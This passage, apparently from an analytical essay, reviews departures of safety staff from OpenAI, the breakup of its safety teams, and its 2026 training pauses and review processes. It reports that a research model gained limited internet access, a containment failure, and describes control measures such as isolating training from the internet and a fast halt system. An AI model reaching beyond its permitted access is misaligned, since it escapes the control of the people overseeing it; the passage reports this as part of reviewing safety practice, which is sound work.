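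Kokotajlo, who had left in April, had a stake in the matter, and he decided who counted as AGI safety staff. He also thought that people had given up individually, not as part of a joint protest. Schulman, who went to Anthropic, said he was not leaving for lack of support and that OpenAI's leaders had been very committed to investing in alignment research. His is the strongest testimony in the company's favour from anyone who left, and he had just been running that research. But whatever people's reasons for leaving, a company that loses half of a small specialist group in a few months can do much less of that group's work.

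OpenAI went on creating and closing teams. Miles Brundage, who advised the company on how ready it and the world were for AGI, left in October 2024. Meyer (2024), in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, thought his exit raised serious questions about OpenAI's culture and direction. OpenAI also disbanded Brundage's team, and in early 2026 it broke up the Mission Alignment team it had set up in September 2024. Together, these changes make it hard to believe that a safety team at OpenAI can count on lasting long enough to finish a four-year project, although any one of them could be the ordinary reorganisation common at fast-growing companies.

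Some of the people who left blamed competition between AI companies as well as OpenAI itself. Steven Adler, a safety researcher whose exit Fortune (2025) covered, called the race to AGI a very risky gamble and said that no laboratory had a solution to alignment. He argued that even a company that wanted to be careful would face competitors who cut corners to catch up. If he is right, another company under the same pressure might have treated the Superalignment team no better.

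In autumn 2026, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, quit and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns...* (October 2026). His resignation is more damaging than most because whoever writes those reports sees both what the company's tests found and what it tells the public. OpenAI responded that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed.

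In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI says that it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. In August it had announced a two-week pause of some of its reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules...* (August 2026). These pauses are the strongest evidence against the claim that products always come first at OpenAI. Eleven days without training its best models is a serious setback for a company in a close race, and the OpenAI that Leike described seems unlikely to have agreed to it.

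But the September pause followed a containment failure, and security and monitoring were both on Leike's list in 2024. OpenAI has since cut frontier training off from the live internet and built a system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. It now also requires a safety case (a written argument from evidence that a system is safe enough) and a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and again before release. The reviews could matter more than the pauses because they come before anything has gone wrong. Their value will depend on whether the reviewers can hold back a model the rest of the company wants to use, which is roughly the power Leike's team lacked when it asked for compute.
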